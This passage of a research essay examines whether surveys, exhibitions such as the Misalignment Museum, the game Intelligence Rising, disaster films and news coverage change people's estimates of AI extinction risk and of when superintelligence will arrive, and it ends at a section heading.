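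How people give their answers can matter as much as what they read. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans on arguments that AI is dangerous, and had them answer with buttons, a slider or a text box. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that participants who used buttons started out with much lower estimates. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to select the same point twice.

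People may have changed their answers to match what they guessed the researcher hoped to hear, which is called a demand effect. The Harvard audience could easily guess, because they had spent an hour listening to a man argue that AI will probably kill everyone and were then asked again whether it will. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and point out that the polling was anonymous, which helps, though many people give polite answers even anonymously. They also take the rise in people's confidence, and the fact that it went together with changes in the estimates, as a sign that minds really changed. I'd expect the same pattern from an audience that had heard one side at length, since a well-told argument leaves people feeling clearer whether it's right or wrong.

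The design of Noah Wilson's 2025 pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, is even more open to this problem. Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI can pursue its goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company, and a story about people gradually losing control. The whole survey took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and 81 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation.

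Wilson did not ask how concerned people were before they read, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after study. He asked whether the reading had changed their concern, which people are bad at judging. The options were lopsided, with one for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for different amounts of "more concerned", so people ticking boxes at random would report more concern 60 per cent of the time. Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and family who, by his own account, had heard him talk about AI risk for months.

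Wilson reports a "moderate" effect on concern (Cohen's *f* of 0.228), but that number measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much they changed people's concern. The differences weren't statistically significant. The story did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, which is worth testing again with more people. Wilson reasonably presents these differences as tentative, but he is much too confident about the 79 per cent.

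### What a comparison group would add

AI Impacts showed each person one of eleven arguments, including a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The dummy gives an estimate of how much of a rise in people's estimates of the danger has nothing to do with the argument. It raised those estimates more than two of the serious arguments did, and it was rated the third most "compelling" of all. Readers might have found it convincing as a claim about music, but that doesn't explain why real arguments for human extinction did worse.

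In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise for the serious arguments was about 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study. The Observatory used whole articles and videos, which presumably persuade people more than a short argument does. The Harvard result, with 33 per cent raising their estimate and 7 per cent lowering it, also looks much less like noise than the poll's 20 and 15 per cent. My guess is that the talk did change some newcomers' estimates, but by less than the headline figures.

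In its first round of polling, AI Impacts put counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A warning's effect may therefore depend largely on whether counterarguments accompany it.

A public debate gives a rough check on this. In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a Canadian audience that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3 per cent swing against the motion. A swing that small might be chance, particularly as the voting system failed and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Still, after hearing four well-informed people discuss extinction for an evening, the audience was, if anything, slightly less worried. The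 debate also differed from the Harvard event, where Kestin raised objections but nobody on stage was arguing for the other side.

Kestin and Soares could easily get a proper comparison by giving the same two surveys to the audience of another book talk in the series, on a different subject. If estimates of AI risk rose there too, the rise would have to come from answering twice or from being in a lecture hall. This wouldn't remove the pressure to agree with the speaker, but a third survey, emailed a month later when Soares was no longer present, might.

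### Whether any of it lasts

None of these studies surveyed people again days or weeks later. Otto writes that earlier research found about half of such effects persist. The Observatory used the same figure for newspaper opinion pieces in an earlier review of its work, so it probably comes from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). That paper reports two randomised experiments in which five opinion pieces shifted views on the policies concerned by 10 to 20 percentage points. The shifts were still detectable after a month, though the World Economic Forum (2018) reported that about half the effect had gone after ten days, with little further decline by day 30.

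Halving the Observatory's 6.8-point rise would leave 3.4 points, a reasonable guess if the whole rise was real persuasion. But people who raised their answers to please a researcher have no reason to keep the change once the survey is over. The op-ed experiments had control groups, which removed this effect from their starting figure if readers and non-readers were equally polite. The Observatory's figure still includes it, so 3.4 may be too high.

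### Nobody asked for a date

None of these studies asked people when they expect superintelligence. They measured awareness (the list of extinction events), perceived likelihood (the percentages), concern, and support for a pause or for regulation. A higher estimate of risk doesn't necessarily mean that people now think superintelligence is closer.

The average answer to the Observatory's question can rise without anyone expecting superintelligence sooner. Suppose Ruth expects superintelligence around 2090, gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving within the next 100 years, and thinks it would have a 15 per cent chance of wiping us out if it does. Her answer would be 0.9 × 0.15, or 13.5 per cent, the same as the average before people saw the articles and videos. To reach the average afterwards, 20.3 per cent, she only has to raise the 15 per cent to about 22.6, and she can still expect superintelligence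 around 2090.

Now suppose an article convinces her that superintelligence will arrive in 2040 and changes nothing else. Because 2040 and 2090 are both within the next century, her answer stays at 13.5 per cent and doesn't show the change that matters most for expected timing.

Her brother, by contrast, gives superintelligence only a 40 per cent chance of ever arriving. If he raised that to 60 per cent, his overall risk estimate could rise from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent without his thinking superintelligence any more dangerous. The year he would expect it to arrive, if it does, could also stay the same.

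The other questions have even less to do with timing. The Harvard question had no time limit. AI Impacts asked people to suppose that humanity does develop very advanced AI, so their answers don't depend directly on whether or when that happens. An earlier date could still raise these estimates indirectly, because less time means fewer chances to make AI safe. Some of the Harvard audience may have reasoned that way, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who just found the argument frightening.

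Warnings about danger may not do much to change when people expect superintelligence to arrive. Coppock and colleagues found that opinion pieces moved people's views on the policy they discussed and had essentially no effect on other issues. The danger described in Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't depend on the year superintelligence is built.

One of Wilson's texts, the summary of expert opinion, did name dates. According to it, AI researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of AI surpassing people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, and the second date was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Wilson asked those readers about concern and regulation. Their average rise in concern was 1.52 on a scale from −1 to 3, almost the same as the average of 1.50 for all four texts.

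Even if he had asked them for a year, the answers might not all have moved in the same direction. The argument from expert opinion was the least successful in AI Impacts' poll. It mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, and a reader commenting on the results pointed out that people who had started with a higher number would come down towards it. Dates could work the same way. Someone like Ruth might read "2047" and bring her date forward by decades. But the typical American in the 2023 AIMS survey who expected AGI at all thought it was two years away, so that person would find 2047 reassuringly late.

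## Art, design, film and games about superintelligence

An article about superintelligence gives people reasons to worry, and an exhibition, film or game lets them experience the future the article describes. The makers of these works hope people will remember the experience and argue about it afterwards, but few have checked whether they do. None of the works about superintelligence described below has evidence as good as the before-and-after figures from the Harvard book talk. The best measurements come from older films about nuclear war and climate change.

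Speculative designers make objects or scenes from an imagined future to start discussion about it. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught at the Royal College of Art in London, made the approach widely known. The designer James Auger argued in *Speculative design: crafting the speculation* (2013) that a speculative design needs a perceptual bridge between the world the audience knows and the invented part of the design. Without one, people dismiss the object as fantasy.

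In 2001 Auger and Jimmy Loizeau designed a telephone that a dentist could implant in a tooth. They never built a working one, but news outlets reported it as a real invention, and *Time* magazine named it one of the best inventions of 2002. The idea was easy to believe because people already had teeth and mobile phones and only had to imagine putting the two together.

Some people came to believe that a technology had already arrived, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts about AI and jobs barely changed anyone's expected arrival date. But nobody counted how many readers believed the tooth was real, and a machine that outthinks everyone is much further from daily life. Superintelligence doesn't resemble any familiar object, so designers have borrowed familiar settings for it, such as a museum, a temple and a rack of magazines.

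### A memorial to humanity

The Misalignment Museum was a temporary exhibition in San Francisco's Mission district in the spring of 2023. Its curator, Audrey Kim, explains the premise in Euronews' *Sorry for killing most of humanity*: AGI has already destroyed most of humanity, realised that this was bad and built a memorial. A monitor at the entrance greeted each visitor with a personalised apology, such as "Sorry for killing most of humanity person with smile cap and moustache", quoted in Dawn's *At San Francisco expo, AI says ‘sorry’ for destroying humanity* (2023).

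The museum displayed *Paperclip Embrace*, two human busts made entirely of paperclips and holding each other. According to TweakTown, it refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips gets better and better at it until it has destroyed humanity and flooded the world with paperclips. Niche Museums also lists robotic spam cans that typed out spam, a self-playing piano with music composed by bacteria, and the Church of GPT, an altar where visitors could talk aloud with the language model. On the lower floor, a machine running GPT-3 wrote spiteful poems in cursive about people.

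The museum is the perceptual bridge because visitors already know how to behave at a memorial. They read the captions as an account of the past, although the disaster has not happened. But Audrey Kim gives no year when she tells the story, so even a visitor who took it entirely seriously would have to guess whether to expect the disaster in 2030 or 2130.

The curator mostly wanted to raise awareness. She said discussion of AI safety had stayed in "niche intellectual circles on Twitter", and she told Mission Local (2023) that having something tangible to look at can increase understanding. According to NBC New York, she thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would extract her atoms but took the possibility seriously.

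There seems to be no published survey of the museum's visitors, so the case for its effect rests on press coverage and the curator's hopes. The coverage matters, since a news agency's report brought the joking apology to far more people than could fit in the building. But those readers did not walk through the rooms, which is supposed to be what makes an exhibition different from an article.

The Ludwig Museum's exhibition *On the Borders of the Singularity* (2022) in Budapest, which included work by Memo Akten and James Bridle, closed on 27 November 2022, three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Visitors to the San Francisco exhibition the following spring had seen four months of chatbot news, so a survey comparing the two audiences would mostly measure ChatGPT's effect. A curator could easily avoid this problem by asking people in the queue when they expect superintelligence, then asking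 people the same question as they leave that afternoon.

In 2025, the art group HOMO_DIGITALIS_3.2.1 organised an exhibition with a claim about timing in its title, *AI ORACULUM – The Future Is Now!*, at the EPO1 gallery in the Czech town of Trutnov. *Technological Singularity*, a later essay by one of the group's members (Mareš, 2026), treats the singularity as a modern myth in which a prophecy leads through a crisis of identity to salvation. Mareš thinks the story's effect on people's expectations matters more than whether the singularity will happen.

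Mareš makes a good case that the story has the form of a prophecy. Books are enough to make that case, but he would have to ask people to find out whether the story shapes expectations. He asked his students about immortality, a related subject, and most answered that mortality is the main motivation in human life. He does not report asking them when, or whether, they expected the singularity.

### Asking a machine god about the future

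In *The Hall of Singularity*, Kim and Kim (2024) describe a virtual-reality work they made at Sogang University in Seoul. The visitor floats in an enormous cosmic temple and moves by making swimming strokes with the hand controllers. At the temple's centre is the Medium of an AI deity. The visitor looks up at it from the floor and asks one question about the future aloud. A veil then hides the Medium for about two minutes, while the visitor swims around watching prophecies that earlier visitors received. When the veil changes colour, the visitor approaches it and enters a closed room, where a 30-second video prophecy plays on every surface.

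Behind the veil, one program turns the question into English text, ChatGPT writes a prophecy and a third program makes the video. Kim and Kim mean the temple as a metaphor for how people turn AI into a myth. Most users reach large models only through an intermediary they don't understand, much as worshippers once relied on oracles and shamans.

The paper describes the design but reports no study of visitors. Such a study would be useful, because the work could easily have the opposite of its intended effect. The two-minute wait comes from a software limitation, but in the temple it feels like a god thinking. Someone who missed the satire might leave more impressed by AI than before.

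In *(Un)making AI Magic*, Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) studied 52 student projects at Delft University of Technology to see which design choices make AI seem magical. They warn that people who are enchanted by a machine tend to misjudge how far to trust it. They still see a place for wonder in design, and point out that cartoon animators delight audiences without persuading anyone that the characters can think. We would have to ask visitors to the Hall whether they treat it as entertainment or as an authority.

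### A contest judged by experts

The Future of Life Institute held a contest in the summer of 2024 for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. According to the institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the contest received more than 180 entries and nine judges awarded $70,000 in prizes. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000 and added a sixth prize, of $20,000, for Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*.

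The film is set in the writers' room of a television series, where the team has to make a superintelligence the villain of the next season. A newcomer with a background in machine learning helps them work out why such a machine would harm anyone. The setting is a clever way to avoid the killer-robot cliché, because the writers can reject the silly versions of the story on screen and raise a sceptical viewer's objections.

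The other winners included six magazine covers from the future, each with a list of sources, and *The Great Plan*, in which a president announces a plan to an ecstatic audience while the people carrying it out wonder what all the new data centres are for. The graphic novel *ZARA MARS* follows a captain flying home from Mars in 2052 who debates the risks of superintelligence with her ship's sentient AI through a link to her mind. Ruth, who expects superintelligence in about 2090, could take the 2052 setting to mean that it will come about 38 years sooner, while a reader who expects AGI within two years could find the date reassuring.

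In its instructions, the institute also told entrants that superintelligence might be coming soon, because AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of such a system by 2027. Researchers in the same survey saw a 50 per cent chance by 2047, which the introduction to the brief leaves out. The 2027 figure is accurate and worth knowing, but an artist who saw only that figure would probably make more urgent work than one who saw both.

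Future of Life Institute's *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024) describes the general public as the main intended audience, but the judges were leaders in the science and communication of AI risk. Their scores show what people who already know the argument think will work on people who don't. Many of their comments are about craft. For example, one judge struggled to stay engaged with an animated guide to extinction risk that lasts an hour and 20 minutes.

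*Ctrl+Cmd*, a game about managing an AI company, was meant to show a balance between progress and its effects on society. One expert player enjoyed it but was confused about how risks led to harms, because nearly every technical advance seemed to lower the score for benefit to humanity.

The institute's published figures count entries and prizes, so they don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The contest did lead to work that might not otherwise exist. The maker of a winning video, an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, thinks Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest.

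### A game with a fast clock

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people run governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had the idea for it after taking part in a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. CSER says one aim of the game is to make radically transformative AI, and its risks, feel more plausible to policy teams and students. The game uses this term for AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did.

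Players usually form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each round stands for two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", where earlier advances unlock later ones. The teams don't know each other's choices until the facilitator resolves them all at once, sometimes with dice, and a team can keep its moves secret even after that. An American election takes place every second round. The world's stability score starts at seven out of ten and has often dropped to two or three by the fourth round.

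An early version had no fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes how one such game ended. In the game's 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1 per cent, but people were mostly content because they had a basic income. Sources had told the *New York Times* that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. After each game, the facilitator revealed what had stayed hidden, and the players discussed what had surprised them.

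In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Races between companies were common, and teams that fell behind often attacked the leader. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Some groups paused development earlier, and those games tended to end better.

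These findings come from the memories of three facilitators, aided by forms they filled in after 17 of the games. They also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this could bias their account, and that they may have steered the stories while running the games.

The game's designers wanted to change how soon players expected advanced AI. They made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had thought. The faster pace also kept world politics recognisable, since less time passed. To the designers' chagrin, real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than they had expected. If the game did lead players to expect advanced AI sooner, it probably made their expectations more accurate.

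Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible" and that the game made transformative AI a normal thing to discuss. They say these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games. CSER says the team also surveys players before and after they play and will publish the results shortly. In 2025 the team still described that research as forthcoming, so there are no published figures on whether players' timelines changed.

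Playing the game could change when people expect superintelligence. A player who expects it in 2090 could spend an afternoon, over five rounds, dealing with its arrival in the mid-2030s, a more memorable and personal experience than reading a leaflet. But the early versions usually continued until radically transformative AI appeared, so its arrival was closer to a rule of the game than a result of play, and players may not have taken it as a forecast. The facilitators also say that players tended to arrive confident about the future of AI and leave with more respect for the uncertainty, which could lead someone confident that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 to expect it later.

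Judging by the usual group sizes, the 43 games reached between 400 and 750 people. Most players were not typical members of the public. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. People who play online get distracted by email. The game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts at a much shorter version hadn't worked.

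These players may have more influence than most groups of their size. They have come from governments, technology firms and think tanks, according to The Living Library, and staff at Google DeepMind have been building on the idea. A game that changed the minds of 50 officials could affect policy even if the change never showed up in opinion polls.

Workshops could easily test whether the game changes when people expect superintelligence. Organisers could randomly assign 12 of 24 participants to play in the morning and the other 12 in the afternoon. At lunch, when only the morning group has played, everyone would give the date they expect superintelligence to arrive. One workshop would be too small to show much, but twenty would put 240 people in each group, enough for a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of about five years if people's dates had a standard deviation of 20 years. The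 test would need somewhat more people than that, because players at the same table influence one another.

### What disaster films did to their audiences

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The television film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths that follow. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. Other researchers found that viewers worried and thought more about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the film with changing public opinion, a stronger claim than the evidence from the time supports.

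The first round of interviews came after weeks of publicity, so some people's views may already have shifted. The network also followed the film with a live discussion in which Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others disagreed about what to do, which may have weakened the film's message. Ronald Reagan, then president, saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

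*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a closer parallel to films about superintelligence, because it takes a real scientific concern and speeds it up absurdly. In the film, climate change shuts down an ocean current and an ice age arrives within days. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film were more concerned about global warming than people who hadn't, and thought disasters such as flooded cities more likely. Only about one in ten adults saw it in a cinema, too few to move national opinion. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to see it, though Leiserowitz tried to account for this by controlling for factors such as their politics.

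In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers became more concerned about climate change and about unrelated problems such as radioactive waste, but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the drama, and many seem to have discounted both.

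The most useful result here for anyone making a film about superintelligence is that a single film made people both more worried and more doubtful that the events on screen would happen. A thriller in which an AI takes over the world in a weekend could leave its audience nervous about AI in general but more certain that a rapid takeover is nonsense.

The effects of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about global warming, were clearer but often short-lived. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that watching it increased people's knowledge, concern and willingness to cut their emissions, but a follow-up a month later showed that willingness didn't necessarily lead to action. Grant Jacobsen found that in the two months after the film's release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further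 away. There was little sign that the same people bought offsets again a year later.

Neither study provides much information about timing. The documentary also had an advantage over films about AI, because Gore could show photographs of glaciers that had already shrunk.

The film people most often mention in connection with AI is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. It opens in Los Angeles in 2029, coincidentally the year Kurzweil expects machines to pass the Turing test. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. That date passed without discrediting AI forecasters, presumably because nobody had taken the film as a forecast. Fiction may avoid the cry-wolf effect because audiences don't treat it as prediction, which also makes it a poor way to convince them of a date.

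There is little research on how such films affect beliefs. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who already disliked killer robots may have been more drawn to the films. The finding also concerns attitudes to policy, not when people expect superintelligence to arrive.

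Documentaries about superintelligence have started to reach cinemas, among them Daniel Roher's *The AI Doc* (2026), in which a film-maker about to become a father tries to find out whether to be afraid. There seems to be no published research on how the documentaries released in 2025 and 2026 affected audiences. Box-office figures measure attendance, but finding out whether viewers now expect superintelligence sooner would require surveying them.

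### "Forget the Singularity"

Some designers think this body of work does harm. In *Forget the Singularity*, Pilling and Coulton (2019) argue that science fiction and statements by people like Elon Musk have taught the public to picture AI as a humanlike mind and encouraged the misconception that AGI is near. Meanwhile, ordinary machine learning makes decisions about loans and parole with little scrutiny. Their most serious example is software used to predict which American defendants would reoffend. It wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk at twice the rate of white defendants.

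Pilling and Coulton also blame designers, who learn to hide the workings of a product so that it feels simple to use. A warm human voice makes a smart speaker seem like a person, when it is really a statistical system matching patterns in data. They suggest deliberately making such voices sound mechanical.

Pilling and Coulton's evidence is a history of fiction and research side by side, from Talos, the giant automaton of Greek myth, to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016. It has some good examples of hype, such as *Life* magazine's 1945 publication of Vannevar Bush's essay about a machine for storing and retrieving documents under a headline saying that machines would start to think. But a history like this can't show that films made anybody expect AGI soon, and they present no audience research.

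Their worry about biased software has held up better than their confidence that AGI was far away, now that AI agents can finish tasks that take an expert twelve hours. Hoes and Gilardi have since tested the distraction argument, and found that extinction headlines didn't reduce concern about present harms.

Pilling and Coulton dislike the choice of future but have nothing against imagining futures. Coulton, a professor of speculative and game design, makes fictional worlds in which new technologies have become mundane. Makers of more dramatic futures can answer that they include the mundane too. The Misalignment Museum had its spam cans, and an endless fake conversation between the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the film-maker Werner Herzog served as a warning about deepfakes. In *Intelligence Rising*, players usually spend the first rounds on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

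As the game goes on, though, the players' attention moves to catastrophe, which is what Pilling and Coulton fear. By then the AI in the game has become far more dangerous, so the players are responding sensibly. The disagreement is over whether the situation in the game resembles the real one.

The claim that popular fiction makes people think AGI is near remains untested, and Lowe and colleagues' study of cinema-goers gives a reason to doubt it. After watching a film in which a disaster unfolds unrealistically fast, viewers found a real disaster of that kind harder to believe in.

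## How news media, companies and governments describe the timing of advanced AI

Most people see news about AI, but few will visit an exhibition or play a strategy game about superintelligence. Hearing repeatedly from journalists, company leaders and officials that superintelligence is close might change when people expect it to arrive, even though reading one short text in an experiment did not. Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of articles and headlines about AI by tone, topic and source, but apparently nobody has counted how often journalists give a date or write "soon".

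### What researchers have counted

In a content analysis, researchers sort texts into categories by fixed rules and count the texts in each. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models write a one-sentence moral for each article, choose a few keywords and rate the tone.

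North American journalists told more cautionary stories about AI than those elsewhere, with more keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "bias" and fewer such as "progress" and "cooperation". About 33 per cent of their AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. But Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that only mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, and 41 per cent of the North American ones were negative. North American journalists were more negative than others in general, and a little less negative about AI than about other subjects. After adjusting for tone, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

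None of this measures timing. "Be careful with AI" could be the moral of an article about biased hiring software or one about superintelligence.

For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* on 40 variables, including whether each article focused on the past, present or future. Ninety per cent focused on the present, and only five were solely about the future. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be complaining about unrealistic visions.

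Those articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after the launch. Coverage rose tenfold, and journalists wrote more about dangers and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

News media can talk more about AI's dangers without talking more about superintelligence. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI that Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. A near-term risk was central to the argument in 31 of them, and a long-term or existential risk in only 11. Academics wrote eight of those 11, including four by one mathematician, but none of the academics was a computer scientist. Politicians wrote none of the 11. The writer of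 one accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of how 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 framed time, probably comes closest to a count of timing language. Even a full count of headlines about the future would not show how far off that future is, since a headline could refer to 2027 or 2090.

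The people journalists quote may also affect how soon advanced AI seems likely to arrive. About three-quarters of the American articles cited a company employee, while only eight articles cited an activist. When every source had a stake in the AI product discussed, 71 per cent of articles mainly described benefits, compared with 12 per cent when no source did. Articles that cited only sources with a stake were also almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future. The grandest language usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

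Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports a similar pattern in an older British study, which found that a third of the sources in news coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The researchers thought the coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. But in 21 per cent of the American articles whose only sources had a stake in AI, the journalist still wrote mainly about costs and problems.

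### Why a count can't show what readers believe

These studies can show what readers were likely to come across, how that changed and who was speaking, but not what readers made of it. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026) announced the American study with the claim that media framing strongly influences expectations about AI. The study analysed articles, not readers, and the paper cautions that audiences rarely adopt a journalist's framing wholesale.

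Swedish newspapers published few opinion pieces about long-term risks from AI, and a year later 72 per cent of Swedes in a survey said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as people. The newspapers might have made their readers doubtful, but editors might also have chosen pieces that suited readers who already had doubts. The strict wording of the survey question might also explain most of the answers.

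In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that the news media influence which subjects people think about more than what they think of them, a theory called agenda-setting. Swedish research cited by Bruinsma and colleagues fits this theory, since issues that got more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. If this is the main effect of coverage, a tenfold rise should make people think about AI more without making them expect superintelligence sooner.

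Researchers have to ask people to find out when they expect advanced AI. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) examines how exposure to news and entertainment about AI relates to people's estimates of AI's development. This comes much closer to addressing whether media shape expectations, though a link could arise because people who already expect AGI soon read more about it.

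### Five frames without a year

Journalists and their sources tend to present advanced AI as a breakthrough, a race, a catastrophe, hype or a threat to jobs. The breakthrough frame makes AGI sound close. Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", as Fortune (2025) reported, but the phrase "coming into view" doesn't specify how soon those systems will arrive.

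Describing AI development as a race suggests urgency, because people don't usually race towards something decades away. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence will win, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), a Romanian news report that drew on CNN. He argued that America couldn't let fear of the risks slow it down while it was competing with China.

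In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found that whether to speed up or slow down is one of three main debates about AI. Both sides of that debate tend to assume that something big is coming, so readers who follow the debate may come to share the assumption without hearing anyone argue for it.

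Headlines about AI catastrophe often use the language of a race. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites one from Barron's that reads "AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert". The headline makes the danger sound present but gives no date for extinction.

The hype frame is the only one of the five that is mainly about timing. Axios' 2025 headline *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* sums up the complaint that technology leaders were still promising the same advances within a few years that they had promised two years earlier. Since then, AI has proved results that mathematicians had sought for a decade or more, so the headline is no longer a good judgement of what AI can do.

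Headlines about jobs tend to be in the present tense. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Swedish business paper *Dagens industri* published an opinion piece titled "AI is redrawing the labour market and our skills needs". The piece argued that Sweden should invest to keep up, and it mentioned no risks. Its readers might conclude that a great change had already begun and still have no opinion about superintelligence.

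Ruth could meet all five in one morning's news and still expect superintelligence in 2090, because none of them includes a year.

### Letters and a scenario

The best-known warnings about AI are vague about dates. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most powerful language models. The signatories specified no other period. A short pause suggests that something might go wrong soon, but it could equally be meant to give people time to write rules for a danger decades away.

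Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention has focused on long-term risk since the letter, citing *New York Times* columns by Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari. But Klein's column appeared on 12 March, ten days before the letter, so journalists had already taken up the subject. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two. The tenfold rise that Ryazanov and colleagues measured covers all these events, so it doesn't show how much of the increase the letter caused. There seems to be no published count of the articles about any of these warnings.

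The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The statement gives no date for superintelligence, which probably helped, since people who expected it in 2030 and people who expected it in 2080 could both sign. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war still hints at urgency, because both are present dangers. In an article about covering the statement, the *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that journalists might have to get used to treating AI as an existential question even while experts disagreed about it.

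*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts its date in the title. It describes in detail how AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. El Louadi (2025), in the critical essay *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes it as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That description is too strong, because the scenario has two endings, and in one of them people slow AI development and keep control.

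The title is also misleading because, as its authors later explained, 2027 was their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive in some other year, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. A reader who remembers only the year 2027 would think she was much more confident in that date than she is, and may decide she was foolish if the year ends without superintelligence.

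In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The preamble attributes its time frame to AI companies, many of which aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The signatories therefore didn't have to agree on a forecast, and a company that objected would have had to say its own plans were unrealistic.

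The statement that researchers at AI companies signed in July 2026 also gave no date. It warned about automated research, and a government that took this warning seriously could watch for signs that such research is speeding up rather than argue about the year advanced AI will arrive.

### Super intelligence by executive order

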